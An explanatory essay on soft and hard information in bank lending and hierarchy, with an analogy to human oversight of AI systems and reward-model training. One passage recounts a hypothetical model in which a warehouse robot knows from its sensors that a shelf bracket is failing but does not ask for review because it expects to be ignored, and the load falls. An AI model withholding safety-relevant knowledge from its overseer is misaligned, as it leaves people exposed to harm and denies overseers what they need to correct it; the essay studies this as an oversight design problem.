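# What relationship lending shows about information that only human overseers hold

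## Hard and soft information, and why lenders study the difference

Relationship lending relies on what a loan officer, the bank employee who gathers information about a borrower, learns through repeated contact. Economists who study it distinguish hard information from soft information. Hard information is usually numerical and keeps its meaning when someone who did not collect it reads it. The meaning of soft information depends on who gathered it and in what context, so nobody can fully write it down and outsiders cannot check it.

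Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, gives the example of a loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company and come to believe that he is honest, prudent and hardworking. Such a borrower is the classic candidate for a "character loan", one without collateral. The officer may well be right, but he can't prove any of those qualities in a report, and a superior who has never met the president can only decide whether to trust the officer's judgment. A home mortgage lender, by contrast, decides mainly on documents such as the applicant's last several tax returns, and a stranger in another city can read the income on those returns and reach the same view.

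The idea is older than the research on banks. Stein (2015), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Role of Small Firms*, traces it to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that some knowledge by its nature "cannot enter into statistics" and so cannot be passed to a central authority in statistical form.

Liberti and Petersen (2018) identify three features of hard information in *Information*, their survey of the field. First, it is almost always numerical, such as sales figures, stock returns or a history of on-time payments. Second, its meaning does not depend on the circumstances in which it was collected, so the recipient knows everything relevant that the sender knew. Third, a bank can separate collecting it from making decisions with it. An applicant's income can be recorded by a mobile app, or by a clerk who doesn't know what decision the figure will be used for. The person who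 collects soft information is often also the one who makes the decision.

Recording information as a number does not by itself make it hard. Suppose a bank told its loan officers to grade every borrower's honesty from 1 to 7. The bank could easily store, send and average the grades. But, as Liberti and Petersen put it, "Your interpretation of a 3 must be the same as mine", and the scale does not guarantee that. One officer might give a 3 to anyone who has never lied to her, another only to borrowers who volunteer bad news early. Liberti and Petersen reprint a form that an international bank's loan officers use to grade clients from 1 to 7 on such matters. For a management's "ability to act decisively", the descriptions range from "proven to be very strong" to "hopeless". Grades 4 and 5 are both described as "good, but untested", so two officers who agree about a manager could still file different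 grades.

The same form asks for the client's market share, with thresholds at 50, 20, 10 and 5 percent. Two officers would seldom disagree on the answer. Liberti and Petersen therefore treat hard and soft as the ends of a continuum. Economists use "hardening" to mean turning soft information into a score, category or other standard record. The *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) from the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, notes that the line between hard and soft can shift in both directions. A loan officer can read a business plan and give it a numerical rating. The figures in a financial statement may mean little to a reader who does not know the applicant's industry.

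Independence from context is the most important of the three marks today. Economists once equated soft information with text because computers could do little with it. Liberti and Petersen observed in 2018 that this was changing, and that the question was how much valuable information is lost when software turns text into a score. A language model can now read a loan officer's notes directly. But if the notes call a borrower "solid", interpreting the word still requires knowing what that officer means by it and whom else she has described that way.

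Economists who study contracts make a related distinction between what others can observe and what they can verify. A fact is verifiable when both parties to a contract, and any third party who might have to enforce it, would read it the same way. A bank can produce records to show that a borrower paid every bill on time. A colleague who sits in on the loan officer's meetings might observe the same frankness and also conclude that the borrower is honest, but that conclusion would still be soft information, because neither of them could prove it to a court or to head office.

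### From the local banker to the credit score

For most of the history of small-business lending, banks had little besides soft information to rely on. Small private firms disclosed almost nothing, and what lenders knew about them "resided in the minds of the firm's bankers" (Petersen and Rajan, 2000, *Does Distance Still Matter?*). Berger and Udell (2001), in *Small Business Credit Availability and Relationship Lending*, describe the loan officer as the repository of a bank's soft information. They argue that this creates agency problems throughout the bank, meaning conflicts between the interests of the decision-maker and those of the organisation they act for. It is also hard for a bank to supervise a loan officer when nobody else there knows the borrower.

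Credit bureaus and computers made it possible to lend without being close to the borrower. Credit scoring condenses an applicant's credit history and characteristics into one number, and the lender approves or rejects most applications based on that number. Using a 1993 survey of American firms with fewer than 500 employees, Petersen and Rajan found that the average distance between firm and lender was 51 miles for relationships that began in the 1970s and 161 miles for those that began in the 1990s. For banks alone, the average rose from 16 miles to 68. A few very distant lenders pull these averages up, and the median distance across the whole sample was nine miles. Petersen and Rajan could only conjecture that information technology was the cause. *The information revolution and small business lending* later supplied some evidence from a different set of loans, in which distances grew slowly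 until 1993 and then much faster. The adoption of credit scoring accounted for at least half of the acceleration.

The change raised the question of who would still get credit. Stein notes that banks that merged in the 1990s tended to cut their lending to small businesses, even though the loans they cut seem on average to have been profitable. He argues that this is because a large organisation has trouble using information that only the local officer holds. Petersen and Rajan raise a related worry, that lenders may ignore firms that are good risks but look bad on paper.

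Hard information has advantages too. It is cheaper to process, it remains available after the employee who collected it leaves, and it gives a loan officer less room to favour a friend. More soft information does not always lead to a better decision, because the officer's impression of the company president can be wrong.

Credit scoring has not replaced the loan officer. In the FDIC's survey of 2022 lending, 46 percent of large banks used a credit-scoring model to automate some small-business decisions, compared with 9 percent of small banks. Only 1 percent of large banks would let the model approve a loan of $1 million or more. For loans of $25,000, 81 percent of small banks and 44 percent of large banks weighed the loan officer's own assessment in most or all cases. People with a say in the decision met the applicant at 89 percent of small banks and 39 percent of large ones. The FDIC concludes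 that small-business lending remains local and staff-intensive. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, likewise argues that AI, which improves the analysis of hard and codifiable data, can coexist with soft information from close relationships.

### The corresponding terms in AI oversight

People who oversee AI systems may be in a position somewhat like the loan officer's. These overseers evaluate, correct or approve what an AI system does, in training or in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. The people who do this include operators who watch single outputs, domain experts who review borderline cases and developers who study the system's behaviour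 over time. Criteria and laws are already written down, so one would expect to find soft information in professional judgment.

Other overseers do their work before the system is in use. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual method for language models. The model produces two answers to the same question and a human annotator chooses the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. From many such labels developers build a reward model, a model that learns from human judgments to give AI outputs a numerical score, and they then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The common statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, links labels to scores. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

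P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores predict an even split between the answers, and a one-point lead predicts that the higher-scoring answer gets about 73 percent of choices. The AI pipeline is the sequence of steps that collect, convert and combine human judgments and use them to train, test or monitor an AI system.

In this report, "the record" means everything stored in a form that the AI system or scoring model can read when it decides. "Private information" means anything a person knows that bears on the decision and is not in the record. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically, between the facts available to the algorithm and whatever else the human decision-maker observes.

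*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) gives an example from a controlled task in which people move between rooms, deliver items and then hand the work over. The system's logs captured every change of room and the exact time of each event, but not the dialogue or the person's intent or strategy. The person could report these but usually not the exact times, and could misremember what had already been done. The researchers deliberately kept the dialogue out of the logs and caution that human reports may add less where logging is more complete.

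The example also shows that private information need not be soft. A request for a particular item is hard information once somebody types it in, and a better log would capture it. A person's sense of what the other party really wanted is harder to record. The remedy for an incomplete record therefore depends on which kind of information is missing.

An AI system can also have information that its overseer lacks. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models an overseer who alone knows what she values and an AI system that has private information about how good its proposed action is. A loan officer's superior at least supervises another person, while an AI system's overseer may have to judge a system that has inspected things she cannot see.

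That is one reason to treat the comparison between lending and AI oversight as an analogy that still needs testing. Another is that a loan officer may know a borrower for years, while an annotator may see a question only once. Banks also eventually learn which borrowers defaulted, but developers often have no later event that shows which of two answers was better. Few studies have made the comparison directly, so extending economists' findings about banks to AI systems is an inference.

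### Four points at which information can be lost

Some information is lost because nobody gathers it. A loan officer who cannot act on what they learn about a borrower, or pass it on convincingly, has less reason to make the effort to learn it. Liberti and Petersen report the same pattern in mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders who meant to sell their loans had little incentive to collect soft information, because the investors buying the loans would see only hard information. An annotator whose only output is a choice between two answers may similarly have little reason to look into why one of them is wrong. This is a prediction from lending, and the strength of the effect will depend on how the annotator's employer sets pay and checks the work.

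Other information stays in someone's head and never enters the record, often because its use becomes clear only later. A loan officer may recall a remark from an old conversation when a new decision makes it relevant, but until then she had no category to file it under. Such knowledge also leaves with the person who has it. Liberti and Petersen cite research by Drexler and Schoar, who found that borrowers were less likely to receive new loans from a bank when their loan officer had left, because departing officers had no incentive to hand over what they knew. In the handover task, the intent missing from the logs would be lost in the same way if nobody asked the outgoing person about it.

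Conversion and summary remove more information. Nineteenth-century credit agencies condensed local opinion about a merchant into two ratings, and a modern credit committee asks for a short file because its time is limited. Liberti and Petersen note, however, that reducing everything to a yes or a no does little harm when no later decision depends on the result. This is often true of a loan approval but not of a preference label, because developers use the label to train a reward model that will score answers the annotator never saw. The label also leaves out the annotator's reasons, so two annotators who choose the same answer for opposite reasons produce identical labels.

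Finally, information can reach the decision-maker without affecting the decision. Liberti and Petersen describe an experiment by Agarwal and Ben-David in which a bank changed its loan officers' incentives to reward them for seeking out new applications. The officers began to rely on favourable hard information and to ignore unfavourable soft information they held.

Tong's model contains a version of this with the roles reversed. A warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf, worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and minus 840 if it is not. The robot's sensors show a failing bracket. The operator cannot see the sensor data and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent, so she values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points and would let it go ahead even if the robot asked for a review. Asking would lose the robot 100 points, and it expects no correction, so it does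 not ask and the load falls. If both sides had understood a request for review as a credible sign of danger, the operator would have stopped the retrieval. The numbers are hypothetical, but the model shows how an agent that expects to be ignored can end up not passing on what it knows.

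## Why approval from above weakens the incentive to learn about a borrower

Learning about a borrower takes visits, phone calls and time spent with the accounts. Whether a loan officer makes the effort depends partly on what will happen to the findings. Stein published the final version of a formal model of this problem in 2002, and a reader can work through it by hand with simple numbers.

### Two offices and four units of capital

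Suppose a bank has two offices, one in Little Rock and one in Tulsa. Each office has a manager who oversees two possible projects. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others. The bank has four units of capital, and each project can take zero, one or two.

Stein writes g(1) and g(2) for what a good project earns on one and two units, and b(1) and b(2) for what a bad project earns. For illustration, let g(1) = 10, g(2) = 18, b(1) = 4 and b(2) = 6. In both projects the second unit adds less than the first, but the second unit in the good project adds 8, which is more than the 4 that a first unit adds in the bad one. Anyone who can tell the two projects apart should therefore put both units in the good one.

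A planner who knew the quality of all four projects would do the following:

| Good projects | Probability | Best use of the four units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | One in each project | 16 |
| 1 | 4/16 | Two in the good project, one in each of two bad ones | 26 |
| 2 | 6/16 | Two in each good project | 36 |
| 3 | 4/16 | Two in one good project, one in each of the other two | 38 |
| 4 | 1/16 | One in each project | 40 |

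Weighted by their probabilities, these outputs average 33.

If the bank is split into two independent firms with two units of capital each, a manager who knows nothing about his projects puts one unit in each. The average project then earns (10 + 4)/2 = 7, and all four together earn 28. A manager who knows everything earns 20 if both projects are good, 18 if one is, and 8 if neither is. The chances are a quarter, a half and a quarter, so his firm averages 16 and the two firms together average 32. This is less than 33 because one time in eight, one firm has two good projects and the other has two bad ones. Moving all the capital to the good projects would then raise output from 28 to 36, but independent firms can't move capital between them.

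For each office, the gain from being informed is 16 − 14 = 2. All of it comes from the case with one good and one bad project, where the informed manager earns 18 and the uninformed one 14. That case occurs half the time, so the gain is (g(2) − g(1) − b(1))/2.

Managers must work to get this knowledge. A manager who makes an effort e learns the quality of both his projects with probability p(e), which rises with effort at a decreasing rate. He stops when the burden of a little more effort would outweigh what it adds to his expected gain, so he makes less effort when the gain is smaller.

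### A boss who can move the money

Suppose the two offices belong to one bank again, with a boss who decides how much capital each receives. She does her own research, which succeeds with probability q. If it succeeds, she learns whether either office is a "star", with two good projects, but she cannot distinguish an office with one good project from an office with none. Asking the managers does not help, because each wants as much capital as possible and would describe both his projects as good whatever he had found. Since his information is soft, he cannot prove that his report is true even when it is.

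When the boss finds exactly one star, she gives it all four units, which earns 36. Leaving one unit with the other office would earn at most 36, and only if its manager were certain to know which project to choose.

This weakens the Little Rock manager's incentive to do research. His research is useful when he has one good and one bad project. But one time in four Tulsa is a star, and if the boss knows it, Little Rock loses its capital and the manager has nothing to invest. If the boss's research always succeeds, the manager's gain from being informed falls from 2 to 1.5. If it succeeds with probability q, his gain is 2 − q/2. The extra capital he receives when his own office is the star does not make up for this, because with four units he puts two in each project, which requires no research.

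The bank does not necessarily lose from this. With a boss who always spots a star, output is 29.5 if the managers know nothing and 32.5 if they know everything, compared with 28 and 32 for independent offices. The boss therefore raises output at any given level of knowledge. To show that she can also lower it, Stein takes the extreme case in which independent managers learn everything and managers under a boss learn nothing, so that output falls from 32 to 29.5. A smaller drop in learning may not lower output. If each manager's chance of learning fell by a quarter, in line with the gain from learning, the independent offices would produce more only if their managers learned more than six times in seven. The model generally predicts less effort under a boss, but whether output also falls depends on how much effort drops.

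The harm comes from the boss's authority, not just her knowledge. If Little Rock were a separate firm, it could still raise two units even if an outside banker knew, as the boss does, that Tulsa was a star. The boss might promise never to move capital between offices, but in his 2015 essay Stein doubts that top management at a large firm can convincingly give up the right to reallocate capital, since access to capital is one of the reasons for being large.

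Hard-working managers also give the boss less reason to investigate, because her research adds 1.5 to output when they know nothing but only 0.5 when they know everything. The same bank could end up with a busy boss and passive managers, or the reverse. Stein extends the argument to a firm with a middle layer of managers. Removing that layer encourages both the people below it and the boss above it to investigate, so extra layers do more harm when information is soft. Economists later tested this prediction inside banks.

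### When managers can prove what they found

The result reverses when information is hard. In this version of the model, the boss does no research and relies on what the managers can show her. If a manager's research succeeds, he can prove the findings with probability z. He shows them if at least one project is good and withholds them if both are bad.

A silent manager may have found nothing or may be unable to prove what he found, so the boss can't treat silence as an admission of bad projects. If managers have provable findings half the time, silence raises the probability of two bad projects from 25 to 40 percent. An office that proves it has two good projects while the other office stays silent receives at least three units.

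Research can now bring a manager more capital, which managers want because Stein assumes they are empire builders. They care about the gross output of everything they control, including the capital itself as well as the return on it. Let a unit of capital be worth 100, so that the earnings above are percentages. Choosing better between projects is still worth 2 to the manager. Stein shows that the chance to win capital adds more than z/4 units of capital, or more than 25 if managers can prove everything they learn. They therefore work harder than they would as independents. If they always learned the truth and could always prove it, the bank could infer that a manager who stayed silent had two bad projects, and it would reach the planner's 33.

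Stein admits that this result looks too favourable to large firms, because the model leaves out everything a manager does besides research. His main claim is that a hierarchy does better with hard information than with soft information.

The same desire for capital also leads managers to produce too much paperwork. Suppose a manager must choose between two kinds of research. The first succeeds 80 percent of the time but yields only soft information. The second yields proof, but succeeds only 8 percent of the time because documentation takes so much of the effort. If the other manager gathers soft information, the first kind is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to him and the second at least 0.08 × 27 = 2.16, so he chooses the second. If both managers do this, the bank's output is about 28.4, when it could have been 31.2. Neither manager bears the full loss from his choice, because most of the capital his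 office gains comes from the other office.

In such a hierarchy, managers may work very hard on well-documented reports that contain little of use. Stein compares these managers to an academic department chair who has already decided to offer someone tenure but still collects outside letters to help persuade the dean, even though the letters may teach the chair nothing.

### Blurred reports and limited time

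Economists have two other explanations for why a superior ends up with less information than the people below. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message but can't check it. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender in equilibrium reports only a range in which the truth lies. The ranges become finer as their interests move closer together.

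Suppose a borrower's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the bank wants to make a loan of exactly that size, and the loan officer always wants one that is 0.1 larger. If the bank believed exact figures, the officer would add 0.1 to each, so the bank cannot rely on them. The officer can credibly send at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The bank responds with a loan at the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. An officer whose borrower is exactly 0.3 would like a loan of 0.4, equally far from both, so he gains nothing by misreporting. If the officer wanted only 0.02 more than the bank, as many as five ranges could be credible.

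The officer in this example knows the borrower's quality perfectly, but information is lost in the report. In Stein's model, the manager may never gather that information at all.

Information can also fail to travel between people who want the same thing. *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) starts from the fact that absorbing new information takes time. People can cut that time by specialising in one type of information, and a firm is worth forming when specialising saves more time than communicating takes. Luis Garicano later applied similar reasoning to knowledge. In his model, workers handle common problems themselves and pass only the unusual ones up to more expert colleagues, because everyone's time is scarce.

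These explanations imply different remedies. If the officer's problem is that someone may take the decision away, giving him the final say should lead him to learn more. A longer meeting with the credit committee helps if time is short, but it does little for an officer whose committee has good reason to distrust him. If his interests were closer to the committee's, his reports would be more precise. A bank can have all of these problems at once, so the fact that head office makes little use of soft information does not show which one is responsible.

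### Formal and real authority

Stein built on a model by Aghion and Tirole. Their paper, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over the decision. A head office may have formal authority over every loan, but if it knows too little to do anything but approve the loan officer's proposals, the officer has real authority.

In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. They may prefer different ones. If the superior learns the answer, which happens with probability E, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts what the subordinate recommends. The subordinate's effort e then satisfies

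(1 − E)b = g′(e),

where b is his private benefit from getting his preferred project and g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. If the superior is informed 60 percent of the time, his own research decides the outcome only in the other 40 percent, and he works less. Handing him formal authority raises his effort but costs the superior control over the choice, a trade-off that matters for the design of oversight.

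In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate is discouraged whether or not he can prove his findings, because an informed superior follows her own preference anyway. In Stein's model, discouragement depends on whether a manager can prove his findings, because the dispute is about how much capital each manager deserves. Stein argues that this difference matters for banking, because discouragement that applied to all information could not explain why large banks would be at more of a disadvantage in small-business lending than in mortgages or credit cards.

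Aghion and Tirole also note that closer monitoring improves behaviour when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. Their own result concerns people who must first find out what the right choice is.

### Overseers who expect to be overruled

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) replaces the superior with an AI system that makes no costly effort and finds the organisation's best project with probability E. In the simplest case, human effort is 1 − E if the system has the final say and 1 − βE if the person does, where β is the share of the benefit from their preferred project that the person would still get from the system's choice. With β = 0.5 and a system that succeeds 60 percent of the time, effort is 0.4 under the system's authority and 0.7 under the person's. If the system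 succeeds 90 percent of the time, effort falls to 0.1 and 0.55.

A mediocre system can even leave the organisation worse off than having no system. Suppose the person's choices serve the organisation perfectly, and a system that succeeds half the time makes the final decision. The person's effort drops to 0.5, and the organisation gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent of what the person would have achieved alone. Athey and colleagues derive this result from theory and offer no data on how people respond.

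We can still infer that effort is most at risk when an overseer has to go and find something out, cares about the outcome, and can't prove the finding to whoever might overrule it. A domain expert who reviews borderline cases could fit this description if judging a case properly meant asking around about what the user was trying to do. An annotator who earns a flat fee and doesn't care which answer wins has little motivation to lose. An overseer who checks outputs against a written rule could well take more care knowing they might be corrected, as in the monitoring case.

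Professional tennis offers a test of that last possibility. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied officials before and after 2006, when players gained the right to challenge line calls. After a challenge, a camera system called Hawk-Eye showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed and could reverse the call. The officials did not become careless. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, their initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

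The kind of error did change. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls just outside the line, while mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 for balls just inside it. An "out" call is more awkward to reverse because play has already stopped and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point, and officials seem to have favoured the mistake that was easier to undo. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, but the pattern also held at events observed both with and without review. There was little room for private information, since the ball was either in or out, so we can learn about monitoring from this setting but very little about an overseer whose judgment no camera could confirm.

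Two of Stein's assumptions have no obvious counterpart in AI oversight. The first is that managers want to build empires. Annotators normally don't build them, since approving an answer brings them no larger budget, and without that reward the case for predicting excessive report-writing is much weaker. The problem might return if an employer promoted overseers according to how many of their warnings management accepted. The second assumption is that managers compete for a fixed stock of capital, so one can lose his funding because a different office did well. Overseers usually have no such stock to compete for. They would more often be overruled by someone who disagreed about the same case, which is closer to Aghion and Tirole's model. The nearest thing to fixed capital may be a senior team's attention, if the team can look into only a few warnings a week.

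Effort can also fall when nobody overrules the overseer. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider a person who checks an AI system's answers and earns a reward for each correct one. Checking changes the result only when the system has made a mistake. If its error rate drops from 10 percent to 1 percent, the reward must be ten times as large to sustain the same effort. They prove that more complicated payment rules do not solve the problem if pay depends only on accuracy, because the required payment grows without limit as errors become rarer. They propose planting some wrong answers and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the system makes mistakes on its own.

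*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people who keep the final decision. Suppose a person would be right 90 percent of the time and the AI system 85 percent, and a correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake −1. Deciding independently is worth only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 more on average than accepting the system's answer. If the effort of thinking the case through outweighs that gain, it is rational to accept the system's answer even though it is less likely to be right.

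Authority also affects motives other than money. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), 274 people supervised simulated drones through ten critical decisions, with an AI system that offered them one, two, four or all six possible actions. Those given only one option performed better because the system was always right. But they felt less autonomy and found the work less meaningful, and both effects grew over the session. The experiment did not test whether they would also have stopped looking for information that the system lacked.

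## What happened to soft information as banks added distance and layers

Stein's model predicts that extra layers of management do more harm when information is soft. This is hard to test inside a bank because banks don't assign borrowers to layers at random. Senior managers usually get the larger and more complicated loans, and soft information may matter less for those loans no matter who decides. Two studies avoid this problem by using written rules that set the hierarchical distance, the number of management layers between the person who gathers information and the person who decides.

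### Which information distant approvers used

Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, studied the credit files of all 424 corporate clients of a large multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. When a firm applied, the bank followed its credit manual to assign the final decision to one of five management levels, based on 19 facts about the application, such as the amount requested, the collateral and the firm's score at the central bank's credit registry. A loan officer began to investigate only after this level was set. The officer collected audited figures, visited the firm, interviewed its managers and graded it from 1 to 7 on 18 criteria, including the managers' professionalism. The file then moved up the hierarchy until it reached the level with authority to approve it. Loan officers had that authority themselves for 27 percent of firms.

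The bank combined the audited figures into an objective index and the officer's grades into a subjective index. Liberti and Mian measured both in standard deviations from the average firm and estimated how much each one moved the approved credit line:

ln(credit) = α + a·High + b₁·H + c₁·(H × High) + b₂·S + c₂·(S × High) + error

H is the objective index and S is the subjective one. High equals 1 if someone at levels 3 to 5 approved the loan and 0 if someone at levels 1 or 2 did. b₁ and b₂ are the weights that low-level approvers put on H and S, and c₁ and c₂ are the changes in those weights for high-level approvers. The theory predicts that c₁ is positive and c₂ is negative.

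In the simplest version, b₁ was −0.04, b₂ was 0.41, c₁ was 0.84 and c₂ was −0.43. Converted into dollars, the estimates imply roughly these credit lines:

| Firm | Low-level approver | High-level approver |
|---|---|---|
| Average on both indices | $5.6 million | $9.5 million |
| One standard deviation better on the officer's grades | $8.4 million | $9.3 million |
| One standard deviation better on the audited figures | $5.4 million | $21.1 million |

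A loan officer's good opinion of a borrower raised the credit line by half when the decision was made close to the officer, but had no effect when the decision was made higher up. Good audited figures had the opposite pattern.

Firms at the high levels were also larger and riskier, so Liberti and Mian added controls for the 19 facts and let each fact alter the weights on both indices. The remaining variation in level comes mostly from the manual's cut-offs, which can send fairly similar firms to different levels. They also compared only firms investigated by the same loan officer, in case the better officers handled the low-level files. With both sets of controls, the weight on the subjective index was 0.68 lower at high levels and the weight on the objective index was 0.82 higher. Both differences are more than twice their standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

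Oddly, low-level approvers gave no separate weight to audited figures. Liberti and Mian suggest that when officers know that they or a close colleague will make the decision, they work the relevant figures into their grades. If so, the meaning of a grade depends partly on who the officer expects to read it.

The weight on the subjective index fell mostly between levels 2 and 3. Among firms with the same loan officer, it was 0.12 lower at level 2 than at level 1, a negligible difference, and 0.87, 0.91 and 0.88 lower at levels 3, 4 and 5. Level 2 approvers always worked in the loan officer's branch. At level 3, 17 of the 54 firms had an approver in that branch. At levels 4 and 5, all approvers worked elsewhere, some of them outside the country.

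Physical separation might therefore matter more than rank. Level 3 allows a direct but small test of this. Approvers in another branch put 0.89 more weight on the objective index, about twice the standard error, and 0.36 less on the subjective index, with a standard error of 0.38. The second result could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that location matters for soft information comes mainly from the sudden change between levels 2 and 3.

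Two further results suggest that the difficulty lies in interpreting the grades. First, the weight on management quality and competitive position fell by 0.58 at high levels. The weight on industry risk, risk policies and access to capital, which outsiders can partly check against published data, fell by only 0.29, which is not clearly different from zero. This division is imperfect, because competitive position includes a grade for market share, which is easy to check. Second, the decline was much smaller when the loan officer had at least seven years at the bank, perhaps because senior managers had learned how to read that officer's grades. But this result is no longer statistically significant if "experienced" means above the median of six years.

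The study has three limits. The officers had already turned their impressions into grades, so the data contain only the soft information that those grades captured. The files cover only approved credit lines, so they don't show how distant managers treated the applicants they rejected. And the fact that distant managers used the grades less doesn't prove that they made worse decisions, since they may be right to discount praise from an officer who likes the client. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profitability between firms approved at high and low levels, but they caution that default is a poor measure here because Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001.

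### An extra manager in the branch

The second study has much better data on how the loans turned out. In *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, Skrastins and Vig (2019) followed a state-owned Indian bank with about 2,000 branches from 1999 to 2006. The bank upgraded a branch if its deposits and loans stayed above a fixed threshold for two years, and downgraded it if they stayed below. The chief executive had set the thresholds before the study period. An upgrade put a more senior manager in charge of the branch, above its existing managers. About 500 branches changed level.

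Skrastins and Vig looked mainly at first-time individual borrowers with loans under 500,000 rupees, or about $11,000. A junior manager could approve these loans before and after a branch was upgraded, but after the upgrade a senior manager in the branch could overrule the decision. Skrastins and Vig compared the change in each reorganised branch with the change over the same period in branches that kept their structure. This removes the effects of permanent differences between branches and of trends that affected the whole bank.

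An added layer reduced new lending by 9.9 percent. The number of new borrowers fell by 4.5 percent and the average loan size by 5.4 percent. Repayment got worse even though banks lent less. The share of lending that was at least 60 days late within a year rose by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 4.2 percent, and the annual return on loans fell by 1 point, from an average of 7 percent. Skrastins and Vig summarise these changes as a 30 percent rise in delinquencies and a 15 percent fall in returns. When they compared branches only with others in the same district, the effects were smaller but still clear, with late payment up 0.9 points and returns down 0.6 points.

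After an upgrade, loan sizes within a branch also varied less, with their standard deviation falling by 9.5 percent. Head office set the interest rates, so a manager who knew that one of two similar-looking applicants was more reliable could act on this mainly by lending that person more. Loan sizes would therefore be expected to vary less if managers knew less about their borrowers or made less use of what they knew.

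For larger loans the upgrade had the opposite effect. A branch had previously sent these applications to a regional office or higher, but its new manager could approve them on the spot. The chance that a branch made any such loan in a given quarter rose by 3.3 percentage points, or about a fifth, and the loans became less uniform. Better information may not be the only reason, since faster decisions may also have attracted borrowers. Decisions inside a branch took about ten days, while outside decisions took two months because the bank sent the files by post. For small and large loans together, late payments still rose and returns fell.

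These results are in some tension with those from Argentina, where a superior in the same branch used the loan officer's grades about as much as the officer did. In India, lending got worse after a superior joined the branch. One possible reason is that the Argentine study measures the use of grades already in the file, while the Indian study measures lending outcomes, which also depend on what junior managers never found out. Another is that junior managers in upgraded branches turned their attention to the larger loans the branch could now make. The published results cannot rule out either explanation.

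#### Where the extra layer helped

An added layer did less harm where bribery was common. Skrastins and Vig used a Transparency International survey of how many people in each state had paid a bribe for banking services, mostly to get a loan. The share ranged from 1.2 percent in West Bengal to 39.2 percent in Bihar. If x is that share written as a decimal, the estimated effect of an added layer on late payment, in percentage points, is

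2.8 − 9.1x.

That gives a rise of 2.7 points in West Bengal. In Bihar it gives 2.8 − 3.6, a fall of about 0.8 points, and the effect is zero where about 31 percent of people have paid a bribe. *(The survey measures bribery by state, so it says little about any particular branch.)*

This is the agency problem described earlier. Freedom from supervision is necessary both for a manager who uses private knowledge to pick good borrowers and for one who uses discretion to sell loans. The extra layer restrains both, so whether it helps depends on which kind of manager is more common.

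Skrastins and Vig found no measurable improvement in repayment or returns after a downgrade removed a layer from a branch. They suggest this was because the bank was slow to move the surplus staff elsewhere. They did find signs of improvement where another branch in the same district was growing and could take the staff.

Skrastins and Vig think the bank as a whole probably gained from the reorganisation, despite the losses on small loans. Upgraded branches took work away from regional offices, which could then spend more time on new business and risk management. The bank's profits rose over the period, and it opened its first branches in 43 districts that had no banks. However, Skrastins and Vig had no second bank to compare it with and make no causal claim.

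### Large banks and distant borrowers

Other researchers have compared whole banks, assuming that larger ones have longer chains of command. Berger, Miller and colleagues (2002), in *Does Function Follow Organizational Form?*, matched 1,131 American firms with fewer than 500 employees to the banks that had most recently lent to them. Firms with formal financial records borrowed from banks about 24 percent larger than those lending to firms of similar size without such records, which suggests that large banks prefer borrowers with hard information.

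It also means that simply comparing large and small banks would be misleading, because their customers differ. Berger and colleagues therefore used differences in bank size that a firm could not choose. Some states had long restricted bank branches, which kept their banks small, and in some towns most of the available banks were large. The table shows their predictions for an otherwise average firm at a bank with $163 million in assets and one with $7.69 billion, the 25th and 75th percentiles of the sample.

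| Relationship between firm and bank | Smaller bank | Larger bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that they deal mainly by phone or mail | 15% | 38% |
| Length of the relationship | 8.8 years | 4.5 years |
| Chance that the bank is the firm's only lender | 74% | 27% |
| Share of bills from suppliers that the firm pays late | 26% | 43% |

The predicted distance between the firm and its branch also more than doubled. Paying suppliers late is an expensive form of credit, so it is a sign that a firm cannot borrow enough elsewhere. Giving up a common 2 percent discount for prompt payment is like borrowing at 43.5 percent a year.

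The results on late bills and on phone or mail contact are the least secure. Both lose statistical significance when Berger and colleagues rely only on state branching rules, and a simple comparison shows no link between bank size and late bills. They argue that this link is hidden because firms with trouble getting credit seek out small banks.

Many of the banks belonged to larger holding companies, and the size of the rest of the group generally made no difference. This fits Stein's argument that a large organisation can still use soft information if it credibly leaves decisions to the people who hold it. If so, finding out who can overrule whom may be more informative than counting layers on an organisation chart.

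Physical distance is also an imperfect measure of lost information. Petersen and Rajan also found that a firm that started a relationship with a lender in 1993 was about 34 percent further from that lender than a similar firm that had started one in 1983. The share of relationships conducted mainly in person fell from 68 percent for those begun in the 1970s to 34 percent for those begun in the 1990s.

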